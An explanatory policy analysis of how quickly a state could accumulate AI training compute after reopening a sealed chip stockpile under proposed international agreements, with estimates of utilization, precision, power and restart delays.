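# How much training compute a state could accumulate in the first months after breaking out of a sealed AI chip stockpile

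## Sealed chip stockpiles and what breakout means

A sealed AI chip stockpile is a store of processors for training AI systems that are switched off and under inspection, and that their owner has agreed not to use. Some proposals for international limits on AI would create such stockpiles because they confine existing chips but leave them in working order. A state that changed its mind could break the seals, plug the machines back in and start training a forbidden model. Other states would then have limited time to notice and respond, and how much time would depend largely on how much computing the state could do in the first few months.

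### Chips, training and compute

AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units are the best-known kind. A large AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights each time to improve the outputs. Models trained with more arithmetic have generally been more capable. The finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of chip as training.

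*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. The agreement would limit the amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models are able to do, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before training it.

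Unlike software, computation requires hardware that inspectors can check. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centers owned by big companies.

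Two quantities come up constantly, and they are easy to mix up because their names are nearly the same. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, one multiplication or addition, and the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, a paper in system dynamics, treats the total as a stock and the rate as a flow, like the water in a bath and the water coming out of the tap. (Engineers often write the rate as FLOPS, with a capital S, which does not help.)

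The usual unit for the rate is the H100-equivalent, which is any quantity of AI chips that together match the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues put that speed at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or roughly 10^15. A newer chip may count as several H100-equivalents and an older one as a fraction. The measure leaves out memory and networking, which also affect training. Scher and colleagues judge these less important than speed, though their rules also cap the memory of an unmonitored cluster.

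Total compute is the rate of computation multiplied by time. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations if they ran at their full theoretical speed, which never happens in real training. At 40% utilization, meaning that 40% of peak speed goes into useful training arithmetic, the same job takes about eighteen days. One H100-equivalent running for a month at that utilization, or one chip-month, yields about 10^21 training FLOP. A million H100s would reach in one month the total that sixteen would need about 5,000 years to reach. An agreement can therefore limit total compute largely by limiting how many chips anyone may run unmonitored.

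### Agreements that keep the chips

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member state must find every cluster of chips on its territory above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. The state must file a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and any serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving any of the chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so a state can't keep working chips by reporting them as scrap.

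Most of these chips would keep running existing AI models under inspection rather than being sealed. The sealed stockpile would come from facilities where monitoring fails. According to MIRI's summary, Article VII requires a facility to shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues also foresee inspectors confirming that chips too unsafe to use are powered off. The size of the stockpile therefore depends on how well inspectors can tell inference from training. Few chips would need to be shut down if they could do this reliably, but a large part of the world's supply might if they could not.

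Scher and colleagues raise the main objection to their own arrangement. If the chips survive, a country that broke the agreement might reach superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If states instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues still favor keeping the chips to preserve their safe uses, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Whether that optimism is justified depends on how much time other states would have to respond.

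A state must give 12 months' notice to withdraw from the agreement, and during that time the other members may act to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Lawful withdrawal would therefore not help a state that wanted its chips back, so a state that intends to use them has a reason not to give notice.

The other proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, which announced it in July 2026 in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group's *Plan A* is a scenario, offered more as a recommendation than a prediction, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the deal involves joint control over the supply of new chips, common knowledge of where all existing chips are, and data centers that both sides can audit.

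Under Plan A, the world keeps building up computing power on a huge scale while the deal lasts, which would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. The United States therefore builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country's machines are within easy reach of its rival and would not survive a breakdown. The compute in "cold storage" would survive. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, one of the plan's co-authors describes this as stashes that both sides return to if the deal fails, smaller than what they had been running and divided roughly according to the balance of power before the deal.

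The co-author gives the principle without percentages. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, provides them in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. According to Forethought, cold storage preserves the pre-deal split of compute, which is 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, whereas the split in 2040 under the plan is 35%, 20% and 45%. If the deal broke down, China would therefore go from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it.

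The 8% deserves some caution because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 15% of the total performance in its dataset to China and 75% to the United States. Those figures describe large AI systems in 2025, while the 8% describes a scenario's world at the end of the decade. Still, using 15% instead of 8% would nearly double the Chinese stockpile and the amount of computation China could do after opening it.

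The proposals also differ legally. Restarting a facility shut under the MIRI draft is a violation. Plan A's cold storage is a reserve that both sides expect to open if the deal collapses, and Forethought notes that the threat of mutual destruction does not cover it. Using sealed chips while the deal still stands would be cheating under either proposal, and the legal difference does not affect how fast the chips compute. The co-author suggests adding chips with a particular safe model built permanently into the hardware. These could run only that model, so they should not count toward a stockpile's training capacity.

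### Breakout and its three clocks

Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Here, it means the moment a party starts using sealed chips for forbidden training, whether openly or in secret. This narrower definition is easier to calculate with because it gives a date from which to count compute.

The response window is the time the other parties have, from that date, to detect the breakout and act before it gives the violator a decisive advantage. Detection alone can take up much of this window. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that audits every month or so would be riskier than continuous public monitoring, since a cheater could start as soon as the auditors left. The other parties then have to decide what to do. Forethought worries most about this step, because a government may be unsure whether the danger is real but will know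 the downsides of acting.

Acting late may not undo the damage either. Forethought notes that a defector could copy its model's weights out of a data center just before an attack destroyed it, and so may keep whatever training it finished inside the window. Forethought is writing about Plan A's enormous running data centers, where it thinks a delay of days could be fatal. A sealed stockpile is smaller and its chips aren't already running, which should give the other side longer to act, but the defector could still copy the weights out before an attack.

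How much longer is hard to discuss without saying what one is timing. People use "breakout time" for at least three different intervals.

The start-up clock stops when the first unsealed chips begin useful training. It measures the bring-up delay, which depends on power, cooling, cables and people. Destroying the chips would lengthen this interval more than any other.

The compute clock runs until the violator's accumulated training compute reaches a stated total, so it is undefined until that total is specified. The one-year breakout time in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal similarly counted the time needed to accumulate enough fissile material for one bomb, excluding the time needed to build the bomb.

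The model clock stops when a dangerous model exists. This clock matters most and is by far the hardest to estimate. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The violator might lose months to failed runs, or save months by starting from an existing model. The weights of many powerful models are public, which is why the MIRI draft puts a separate, tighter cap on further training of old models. Forethought raises another shortcut under Plan A, where companies publish new algorithms and the authorities then forbid the dangerous ones. A defector could adopt the forbidden techniques almost at once.

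Much of the disagreement about stored chips comes from switching between these clocks. The decade that Scher and colleagues expect dismantling the chips to gain is mostly time spent rebuilding infrastructure, before any training starts. Kokotajlo is using the model clock, and talking about machines that are already running, when he says that a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 because of all the new data centers. Neither figure is an estimate of how long a state with a warehouse of switched-off chips would need to reach a given amount of compute.

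### A base case

To illustrate that interval, suppose a state breaks out with a sealed stockpile of 1 million H100-equivalents. The first chips begin useful training two months later. The number of working chips then rises linearly until the whole stockpile is running at the end of month six. Utilization is 40% throughout. These round numbers and the totals calculated from them are illustrative, and none of the inputs are estimates from the proposals.

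A major power could plausibly hold a million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $31 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s. If the trends described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would alone contain two million chips, most of them presumably faster than an H100. Under Plan A's reported split, China's 8% share would come to a million H100-equivalents if the world reserve were 12.5 million, and America's 80% share would come to a million if the reserve were only 1.25 million.

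The base case assumes that the first chips come on two months after breakout. How long the state then needs to reach a given compute total depends heavily on the total chosen. The stockpile passes 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for a single training run, about three days after the first chips come on. It takes nearly three months from that same point to pass 10^27 FLOP, a little before the end of month five. The three-day figure is rough because real chips come on in blocks rather than smoothly, but the state would exceed a limit that low almost as soon as training began.

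The four assumptions determine how much training compute the state has accumulated by the end of any month. Under these assumptions, the total grows by about 10^27 FLOP a month once everything is running. With the same delays and utilization, a tenth of the chips would give a tenth of the compute on every date. The model clock also depends on how much of the compute can go into one model, what the best algorithms can do with it, and whether the state uses some of it for research into better algorithms.

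## From chips to training FLOP per month

The base case's 10^27 training FLOP a month, once every chip is running, is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

One H100-equivalent running at its 16-bit peak of 10^15 operations per second would perform 2.63 × 10^21 operations in an average month of 2.63 million seconds. At 40% utilization, it would perform 1.05 × 10^21. Rounding this to 10^21 operations per chip-month introduces an error of 5%, far smaller than the other uncertainties.

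The table applies the formula to fleets of different sizes, assuming every chip runs all month at 40% utilization. The last column shows how long each fleet would take to perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's ceiling for a single training run.

| H100-equivalents | Training FLOP per month | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days |
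| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 7 hours |
| 1 million | 1.1 × 10^27 | 42 minutes |
| 20 million (world stock, end of 2025) | 2.1 × 10^28 | 2 minutes |

The shortest times come only from dividing a model's training compute by the chips' combined speed. Nobody could train a model in 42 minutes on a million chips, because each training step needs the result of the previous one. The monthly totals are more realistic, since a state could split that compute among several training runs.

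### The world stock

The figure of 20 million H100-equivalents comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about that many by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes two, about 12 million.

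These numbers are rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports. Most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of two. It does not subtract retired chips, though most of the stock is too new for that to matter much. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives a figure of roughly 20 million, but for physical chips shipped by late 2025. The two figures are in different units and match only by coincidence.

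The stock is much larger now. The estimates above imply sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, cumulative sales reached roughly 40 million by the end of September and will be near 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolates from two rounded numbers, but it fits the scale of recent shipments. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, projected 40 million for 2026. Chip production seems to be running slightly ahead of that forecast.

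For a breakout, one country's share matters more than the world total. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, which would be about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The base case's million chips would be half of that, and a little under 60% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the time.

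China's total is uncertain partly because smugglers supplied much of it. Epoch AI puts the smuggled compute at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. A national register would be most likely to miss these chips. Tracking large sites wouldn't remove this uncertainty either. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the 60-odd giant data centers in Epoch AI's data had capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, and some of those sites were still under construction.

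### Numerical precision

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number in a calculation. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI says that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit speed.

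Some newer chips can compute at even lower precision. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, by Dean's figures, and 9 × 10^15 at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. If a stockpile consisted entirely of B200s and kept 40% utilization at 4-bit speed, each H100-equivalent would yield about 3.8 × 10^21 operations a month, nearly four times the central value. A stockpile of H100s could not make this gain, because the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink numbers below the 8 or 4 bits now common.

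Low precision speeds up real training less than the specifications suggest, because rounding errors build up and engineers keep the most sensitive calculations at 16 bits or more. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a test on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Each chip performed between 385 and 432 trillion useful operations per second, depending on how one counts part of the calculation. That is 39–44% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only about 20% of its 8-bit peak.

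The same run can therefore be correctly described as having 40% utilization relative to the chip's 16-bit speed or 20% relative to its 8-bit speed. Combining the 40% with the 8-bit speed would double the result. This mistake is easy to make because the MIRI draft defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed and Epoch AI defines it by 8-bit speed. The number of H100-equivalents in a stockpile is about the same under either definition, since most chips speed up by the same factor when precision halves, but the number of operations per second differs. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, yet its measured speeds work out to between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^21 operations per chip-month, almost exactly the base-case value.

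### Utilization and hardware failures

Even in a well-run cluster, a chip does less than half the useful computation it theoretically could. Its arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and some steps in training use much slower circuits than those the advertised peak is based on.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models whose largest has 405 billion weights, gives unusually detailed measurements of utilization. Utilization was 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, and it fell to 38% when Meta trained the model on very long texts. It was slightly lower on 16,384 chips than on 8,192 because Meta kept the total amount of text per training step fixed, which left less work for each group of chips. A single run spread over hundreds of thousands of chips could lose more utilization for the same reason.

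Meta's figures are two years old, and DeepSeek's from 2025 fall in nearly the same range. Dean also assumes 40% in his forecast. Newer measurements from the leading companies would be better evidence, but those companies publish little about how they train their models. Epoch AI notes that even the total training compute of closed frontier models has been poorly documented since early 2025.

These percentages apply while training is running, and hardware failures often stop it. In a large run the chips work in sync, so one broken part can halt all of them. Engineers then restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and lose any work done since it was saved. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, and traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster still spent more than 90% of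 the time on useful training. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives 37%, so the base case's 40% is slightly high if it also has to cover lost time.

Failures interrupt a training run more often when it uses more chips. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes and a run on a million chips every three minutes. If each stop cost ten minutes, the smaller run would lose a third of its time and the larger one would make no progress. Engineers can avoid this by keeping spare chips ready, letting the working chips continue, or splitting the chips among separate runs. Sixty-one runs of Meta's size would use a million chips, and each would fail only once every three hours. A loss of around 10% is therefore a reasonable allowance when estimating a stockpile's total compute.

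### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less fully

The measurements so far come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. All the text is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight they fetch from memory in thousands of calculations.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later in training. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the answers, which the model has to do one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

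To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip performs one operation for each byte it reads. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis, and in the time it takes to read one byte it could perform about 300 operations. Writing a single answer would therefore use about a third of 1% of the chip's arithmetic speed. This is why, as Epoch AI points out, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) often limits inference more than arithmetic does.

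The obvious remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that the chips read each weight once for all of them. About 300 simultaneous answers would in theory keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, but the chips must also store intermediate results for every token of every answer and reread them at each step. With long answers, these results soon fill the memory.

When a server with eight H100s runs the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the weights take up 140 of its 640 gigabytes of memory. The intermediate results take about a third of a megabyte per token, or 10 gigabytes for an answer of 30,000 tokens, so the remaining memory holds only about 50 such answers at once. Reading everything in memory to produce the next token of each answer takes about 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take less than 1.5 milliseconds at peak speed, so utilization is about 6%.

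That example is deliberately unfavorable. Shorter answers, models with more compact intermediate results, and chips with more memory would all raise utilization. But the example also leaves out the time chips may sit idle waiting for the last answer to finish, since some answers take much longer than others.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the chips spend 80% of their time generating answers at 10% utilization and 20% adjusting weights at 40%. Average utilization is then 16%, and a chip-month yields about 4 × 10^20 operations instead of 10^21. Dean expected leading companies to shift compute from pretraining toward later stages of training and generating synthetic training data. Both involve generating a lot of text, so the 40% utilization measured in pretraining may apply to a shrinking share of frontier developers' compute. A state would not necessarily make proportionately less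 progress, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model more than one spent on further pretraining.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Reading memory can take much longer than arithmetic, so a unit based only on arithmetic speed will misstate how useful some chips are. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it performs the same number of operations per second as the H100. However, it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it 43% faster. The two chips are nearly interchangeable for pretraining, but the H200 is considerably better for generating long answers.

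Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the growth of the world stock's raw computing speed with that of an index of its inference performance. The index grew 4.6-fold over the year while computing speed grew 2.6-fold, so an average H100-equivalent in the newer stock could do about 1.8 times as much inference as one in the stock a year before. A state that wanted to use its stockpile mainly for reinforcement learning would therefore gain more from recent chips than from older chips with the same number of H100-equivalents.

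The unit also doesn't account for the speed of the links between chips. DeepSeek's H800s count as full H100-equivalents, although the links between chips in the same server run at less than half the H100's speed. DeepSeek still reached about 40% of 16-bit peak, but it designed its model and software around the slow links. A less skilled team with the same chips would probably have done worse.

Mixing old and new chips can also reduce the compute available for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 as having about 1.5 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) for each chip of the newer Blackwell generation, and counts each Blackwell as 2.53 H100-equivalents. A sealed stockpile with the same mix would need about 370,000 Hoppers and 250,000 Blackwells to total a million H100-equivalents. If engineers gave every chip an equal share of one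 training run, the Blackwells would finish early and sit idle until the Hoppers finished. The fleet would then perform like 620,000 H100s, a loss of 38%. Engineers could recover most of this loss by giving the faster chips more work or by using each generation for a separate run.

Age by itself is less of a handicap. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of frontier training about four years after its release, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar and per watt. A state in a hurry would care much less about those advantages if it had already paid for its chips.

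### A range for the chip-month

In the formula, the length of a month is fixed and the stockpile determines the number of chips. The other two numbers are peak speed, which depends on precision, and utilization, which here includes time lost to failures. The low case below combines the reinforcement-learning illustration with a 10% loss to failures. The high case assumes a state keeps 40% utilization at the full 8-bit speed, about twice what DeepSeek achieved.

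| Case | Peak speed (operations per second) | Utilization | FLOP per chip-month | Million-chip stockpile, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^15 | 14% | 4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Central | 10^15 | 40% | 1 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^27 |
| High | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^27 |

The high value is between five and six times the low one. Utilization changes the result by a factor of 2.8 and precision by a factor of 2, while hardware failures contribute only about a tenth. Utilization varies this much because it depends on the kind of training. On these assumptions, a state that pretrained a new model would accumulate training FLOP about two and a half times as fast as one that used its chips for reinforcement learning on a model it already had.

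## Delays between breaking the seals and full operation

A million H100-equivalents yield about 10^27 training FLOP a month when all of them are running, but most are still off in the first months after a breakout. The compute a state accumulates therefore depends on when its chips come on as well as how many it has. The total by any date is the area under a graph of the working chips' monthly output up to that date.

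### The area under the ramp

Let M be the monthly output of the full stockpile, d the bring-up delay and r the length of the ramp, both in months. Monthly output is zero until d, rises linearly to M over the next r months and then stays there.

During the ramp, the area is a triangle. At time t its base is t − d and its height is M(t − d)/r, so:

accumulated compute = M(t − d)² / 2r

By the end of the ramp this comes to Mr/2. Each later month adds M, so from then on:

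accumulated compute = M(t − d − r/2)

Once the ramp is over, the state has accumulated as much compute as if every chip had started running at once halfway through the ramp. In the base case, where d is two months and r is four months, that halfway point is the end of month four.

| Months since breakout | Working H100-equivalents | Accumulated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 250,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
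| 4 | 500,000 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 750,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 6 | 1 million | 2 × 10^27 |
| 9 | 1 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| 12 | 1 million | 8 × 10^27 |

Total compute grows with the square of the time since the first chips came on, so the state does only a quarter of its first year's computing in the first six months. Small errors in the delay therefore matter a lot early on. If the first chips came on a month later, the total would fall by three quarters at month four but by only an eighth at month twelve.

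The formulas also give the time a state needs to reach a compute total C. This time is d + √(2rC/M) if the state reaches C during the ramp, and C/M + d + r/2 if it reaches C later. In the base case, the state reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.9 months and 10^28 FLOP after 14 months.

### Construction time and start-up time

Nobody has yet restarted a sealed stockpile, so the best evidence for d and r comes from companies that opened large data centers in a hurry. Their timetables include building the data center and its power supply as well as starting up the chips. A state whose chips are still in their racks could skip most of the construction.

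The best-known case is Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI set up in Memphis in 2024. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company was told the job would take 24 months and finished it in four. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, say that even 16 months would normally be very impressive. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work on the site, a former Electrolux building, began on April 24, 2024. The site had 25,000 H100s by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2.

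Start-up took far less time than construction. NVIDIA, which helped build the site, says the whole project took 122 days, but training began only 19 days after the first rack arrived.

The 122 days leave out some of the preparation. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article on the project, dates the building's purchase to December 2023 and says the water infrastructure was already there. The end date is also uncertain. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* relayed a Tom's Hardware warning that it was unclear how many chips in such clusters were working, because engineers need time to debug them and find enough power. xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, but Epoch AI dates that total to February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000.

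Newer sites are as large as the base case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a Texas campus of eight buildings with 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Crews began clearing the land in May 2024, and the first racks arrived in June 2025. A month later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* reported that early training and inference jobs were running. The first building, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, was fully working by late September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings came online in early November 2026, about 17 months after the first racks arrived. Most of that time went into finishing the other buildings.

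The fastest site of this size is xAI's second Memphis data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the start of land clearing in February 2025, the first 278,000 H100-equivalents nearly eight months later, in October, and a total of 1.11 million after another eight months, in June 2026. Half of that total came online in the last ten weeks, at about 240,000 H100-equivalents a month.

The base-case ramp adds 250,000 a month, so it assumes that a state can match that best stretch for four months in a row. This would be ambitious if the state had to install its chips, but less so if it only had to switch them on. The type of chip also matters, because the last block at Colossus 2 consisted of about 220,000 new processors, each worth some 2.5 H100s. A state with a stockpile of actual H100s would have to start two and a half times as many chips a month to keep the same pace.

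### Finding the power

A million H100-equivalents need between half a gigawatt and two gigawatts, depending mostly on the age of the chips. Colossus 1 had 139 megawatts of IT power (power for servers and network equipment) when it held 100,000 H100s, so a million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that cooling and electrical losses bring a site's peak demand to between 1.2 and 1.4 times its IT power, so the total would be 1.7 to 1.9 gigawatts.

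Newer chips do more computing per watt. Abilene uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI estimates its peak demand at 147 megawatts per building, or about 1.15 gigawatts per million H100-equivalents. That is well above the 0.7 gigawatts implied by Dean's forecast for 2026, although that forecast was an average for the whole industry. A site planned for 2028 in Shackelford County, Texas, would run 4.2 million H100-equivalents on 2 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At that efficiency, a million H100-equivalents would need just under half a gigawatt.

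Many large economies could supply two gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the UK, so two gigawatts would be about 2%, 3% and 6%.

Getting the electricity to the chips is harder. If the chips were sealed in the data center where they used to run, the site once had a large enough grid connection, but after a few years the grid operator may well have promised the unused gigawatt to someone else. Berg and Ho note that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build, but argue that a government could requisition existing ones, such as a 2.2-gigawatt nuclear plant 128 miles from Abilene. The state would still need transmission lines and a substation to bring that power to the chips.

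xAI's experience suggests how long a hurried connection takes. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, the company built its own substation in 97 days and had 35 gas turbines on site. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, approved 150 megawatts of grid service only in November 2024, two months after the first 100,000 chips came online. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A government in a hurry could waive the permits, but it would still need to have the turbines and transformers or be able to seize them.

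A state could start before it had enough power for the whole stockpile. With 500 megawatts it could run Blackwell chips equivalent to about 430,000 H100s, or 250,000 to 300,000 actual H100s. It could also divide the stockpile among ten sites the size of the original Colossus, each needing less than 200 megawatts. A power shortage would then slow the ramp to full operation more than it would delay the start.

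### Three ways to store the chips

Sealed chips could stay in their racks, with or without power to the hall, or be moved to a warehouse. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is compatible with keeping them racked in a powered hall, since it would let large data centers stay where they are.

In a powered hall, the staff would restart the coolant pumps, check for leaks, turn on the servers, replace dead parts and test the links between chips. Then they would load the software and data and run short trial jobs. Some steps have to happen in order, because the chips can't run without coolant and nobody can test the links until the chips are on. But different crews could work on different rows at the same time, and programmers could prepare the training software elsewhere before the breakout. The first rows could start training while crews tested the rest. Abilene's first jobs ran about a month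 after its first racks arrived, so a one-month delay seems reasonable. A two-month ramp would be twice as fast as Colossus 2's best stretch, but here the crews would have nothing to build or install.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that gathering chips in one facility lets its operator cut the power to all of them from a single point. A state that controlled the building could restore the power almost as easily. The delay would be substantial only if inspectors had had the transformers and switchgear removed or the grid connection now served someone else. Other crews could flush the cooling pipes, check the cables and replace parts while electricians restored the supply, but full testing would have to wait for the electricity. xAI spent 97 days on its substation, which suggests a delay of about three months. The ramp to full operation might take four months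 if power arrived in blocks.

If the chips are in a warehouse, workers must also transport them, mount them in racks and connect them to power, coolant and the network. A million H100s would fill 125,000 of the usual eight-chip servers, while Blackwell chips with the same total computing speed would fill about 5,500 racks of 72. Manufacturers design this equipment for quick installation. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* describes coolant hoses that technicians can disconnect with one hand. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*, xAI treated the rack as a standard, repeatable block.

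The time from breaking the seals to full operation depends mainly on whether a suitable hall exists. If one is ready, with power and cooling, the first racks could be training within a month, and a six-month ramp would be faster than Colossus 2's average pace but slower than its best. If the state has only an empty shell, first operation could take 150 days, the time Epoch AI allows after the roof is finished. If it has to start from bare land, Colossus 2's timetable implies a delay of about eight months and then a ramp of about eight more. Most sites take longer than that. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the time from construction to operation in Epoch AI's data ranges from just over a year to 3.6 years.

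The table applies the ramp formulas to these delays and ramps, which are rough assumptions based on the build times above.

| Storage | Delay (months) | Ramp (months) | FLOP by month 3 | FLOP by month 6 | FLOP by month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In racks, powered hall | 1 | 2 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| Base case | 2 | 4 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^27 |
| In racks, power equipment removed | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 7.0 × 10^27 |
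| Warehouse, hall ready | 1 | 6 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^27 |
| Warehouse, hall not yet built | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

Moving the chips to a warehouse would delay a state only slightly if it had a powered hall ready for them. On these assumptions, that state would stay ahead of one whose chips were already in racks but had no power supply. Such halls would probably exist, because the MIRI draft lets most chips go on running existing models. A state could replace the permitted chips with the sealed ones, although it would be quicker to start training on the permitted chips as well.

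*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a country outside an agreement that has just acquired chips and is starting to build a data center for them. Finke recommends requiring members to give four months' notice before withdrawing, partly because the fastest data center took about four months to build. xAI also needed about four months for its first 100,000 chips, a tenth of the base-case stockpile. The fastest planned gigawatt site, which Finke also cites, will take twelve months. A country could still build at a larger scale in four months if it had ten suitable buildings and enough crews and equipment to fit them out at the same time.

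### Dead chips and missing cables

Some chips may not work after years in storage. If a fraction s survives, the stockpile's full output falls from M to sM and every total falls in the same proportion. With 80% of the chips working, the base case gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by month six and 6.4 × 10^27 by month twelve. The 80% is only an illustration, because the H100 went on sale in 2022 and nobody knows how well such chips keep for a decade.

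Even a small share of dead chips could also delay full operation. If 5% fail at random, about a third of eight-chip servers and nearly all 72-chip racks will contain at least one dead chip. Engineers would have to replace the dead chips or set up the software to work around them.

A shortage of network equipment would slow the ramp more directly. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore replace the fast cables with slow ones and leave the chips able to run models but not to train them. A state that broke out would then have to find or make enough fast cables and switches for the whole stockpile. (Chips with slow links might still be useful for generating answers in reinforcement learning.)

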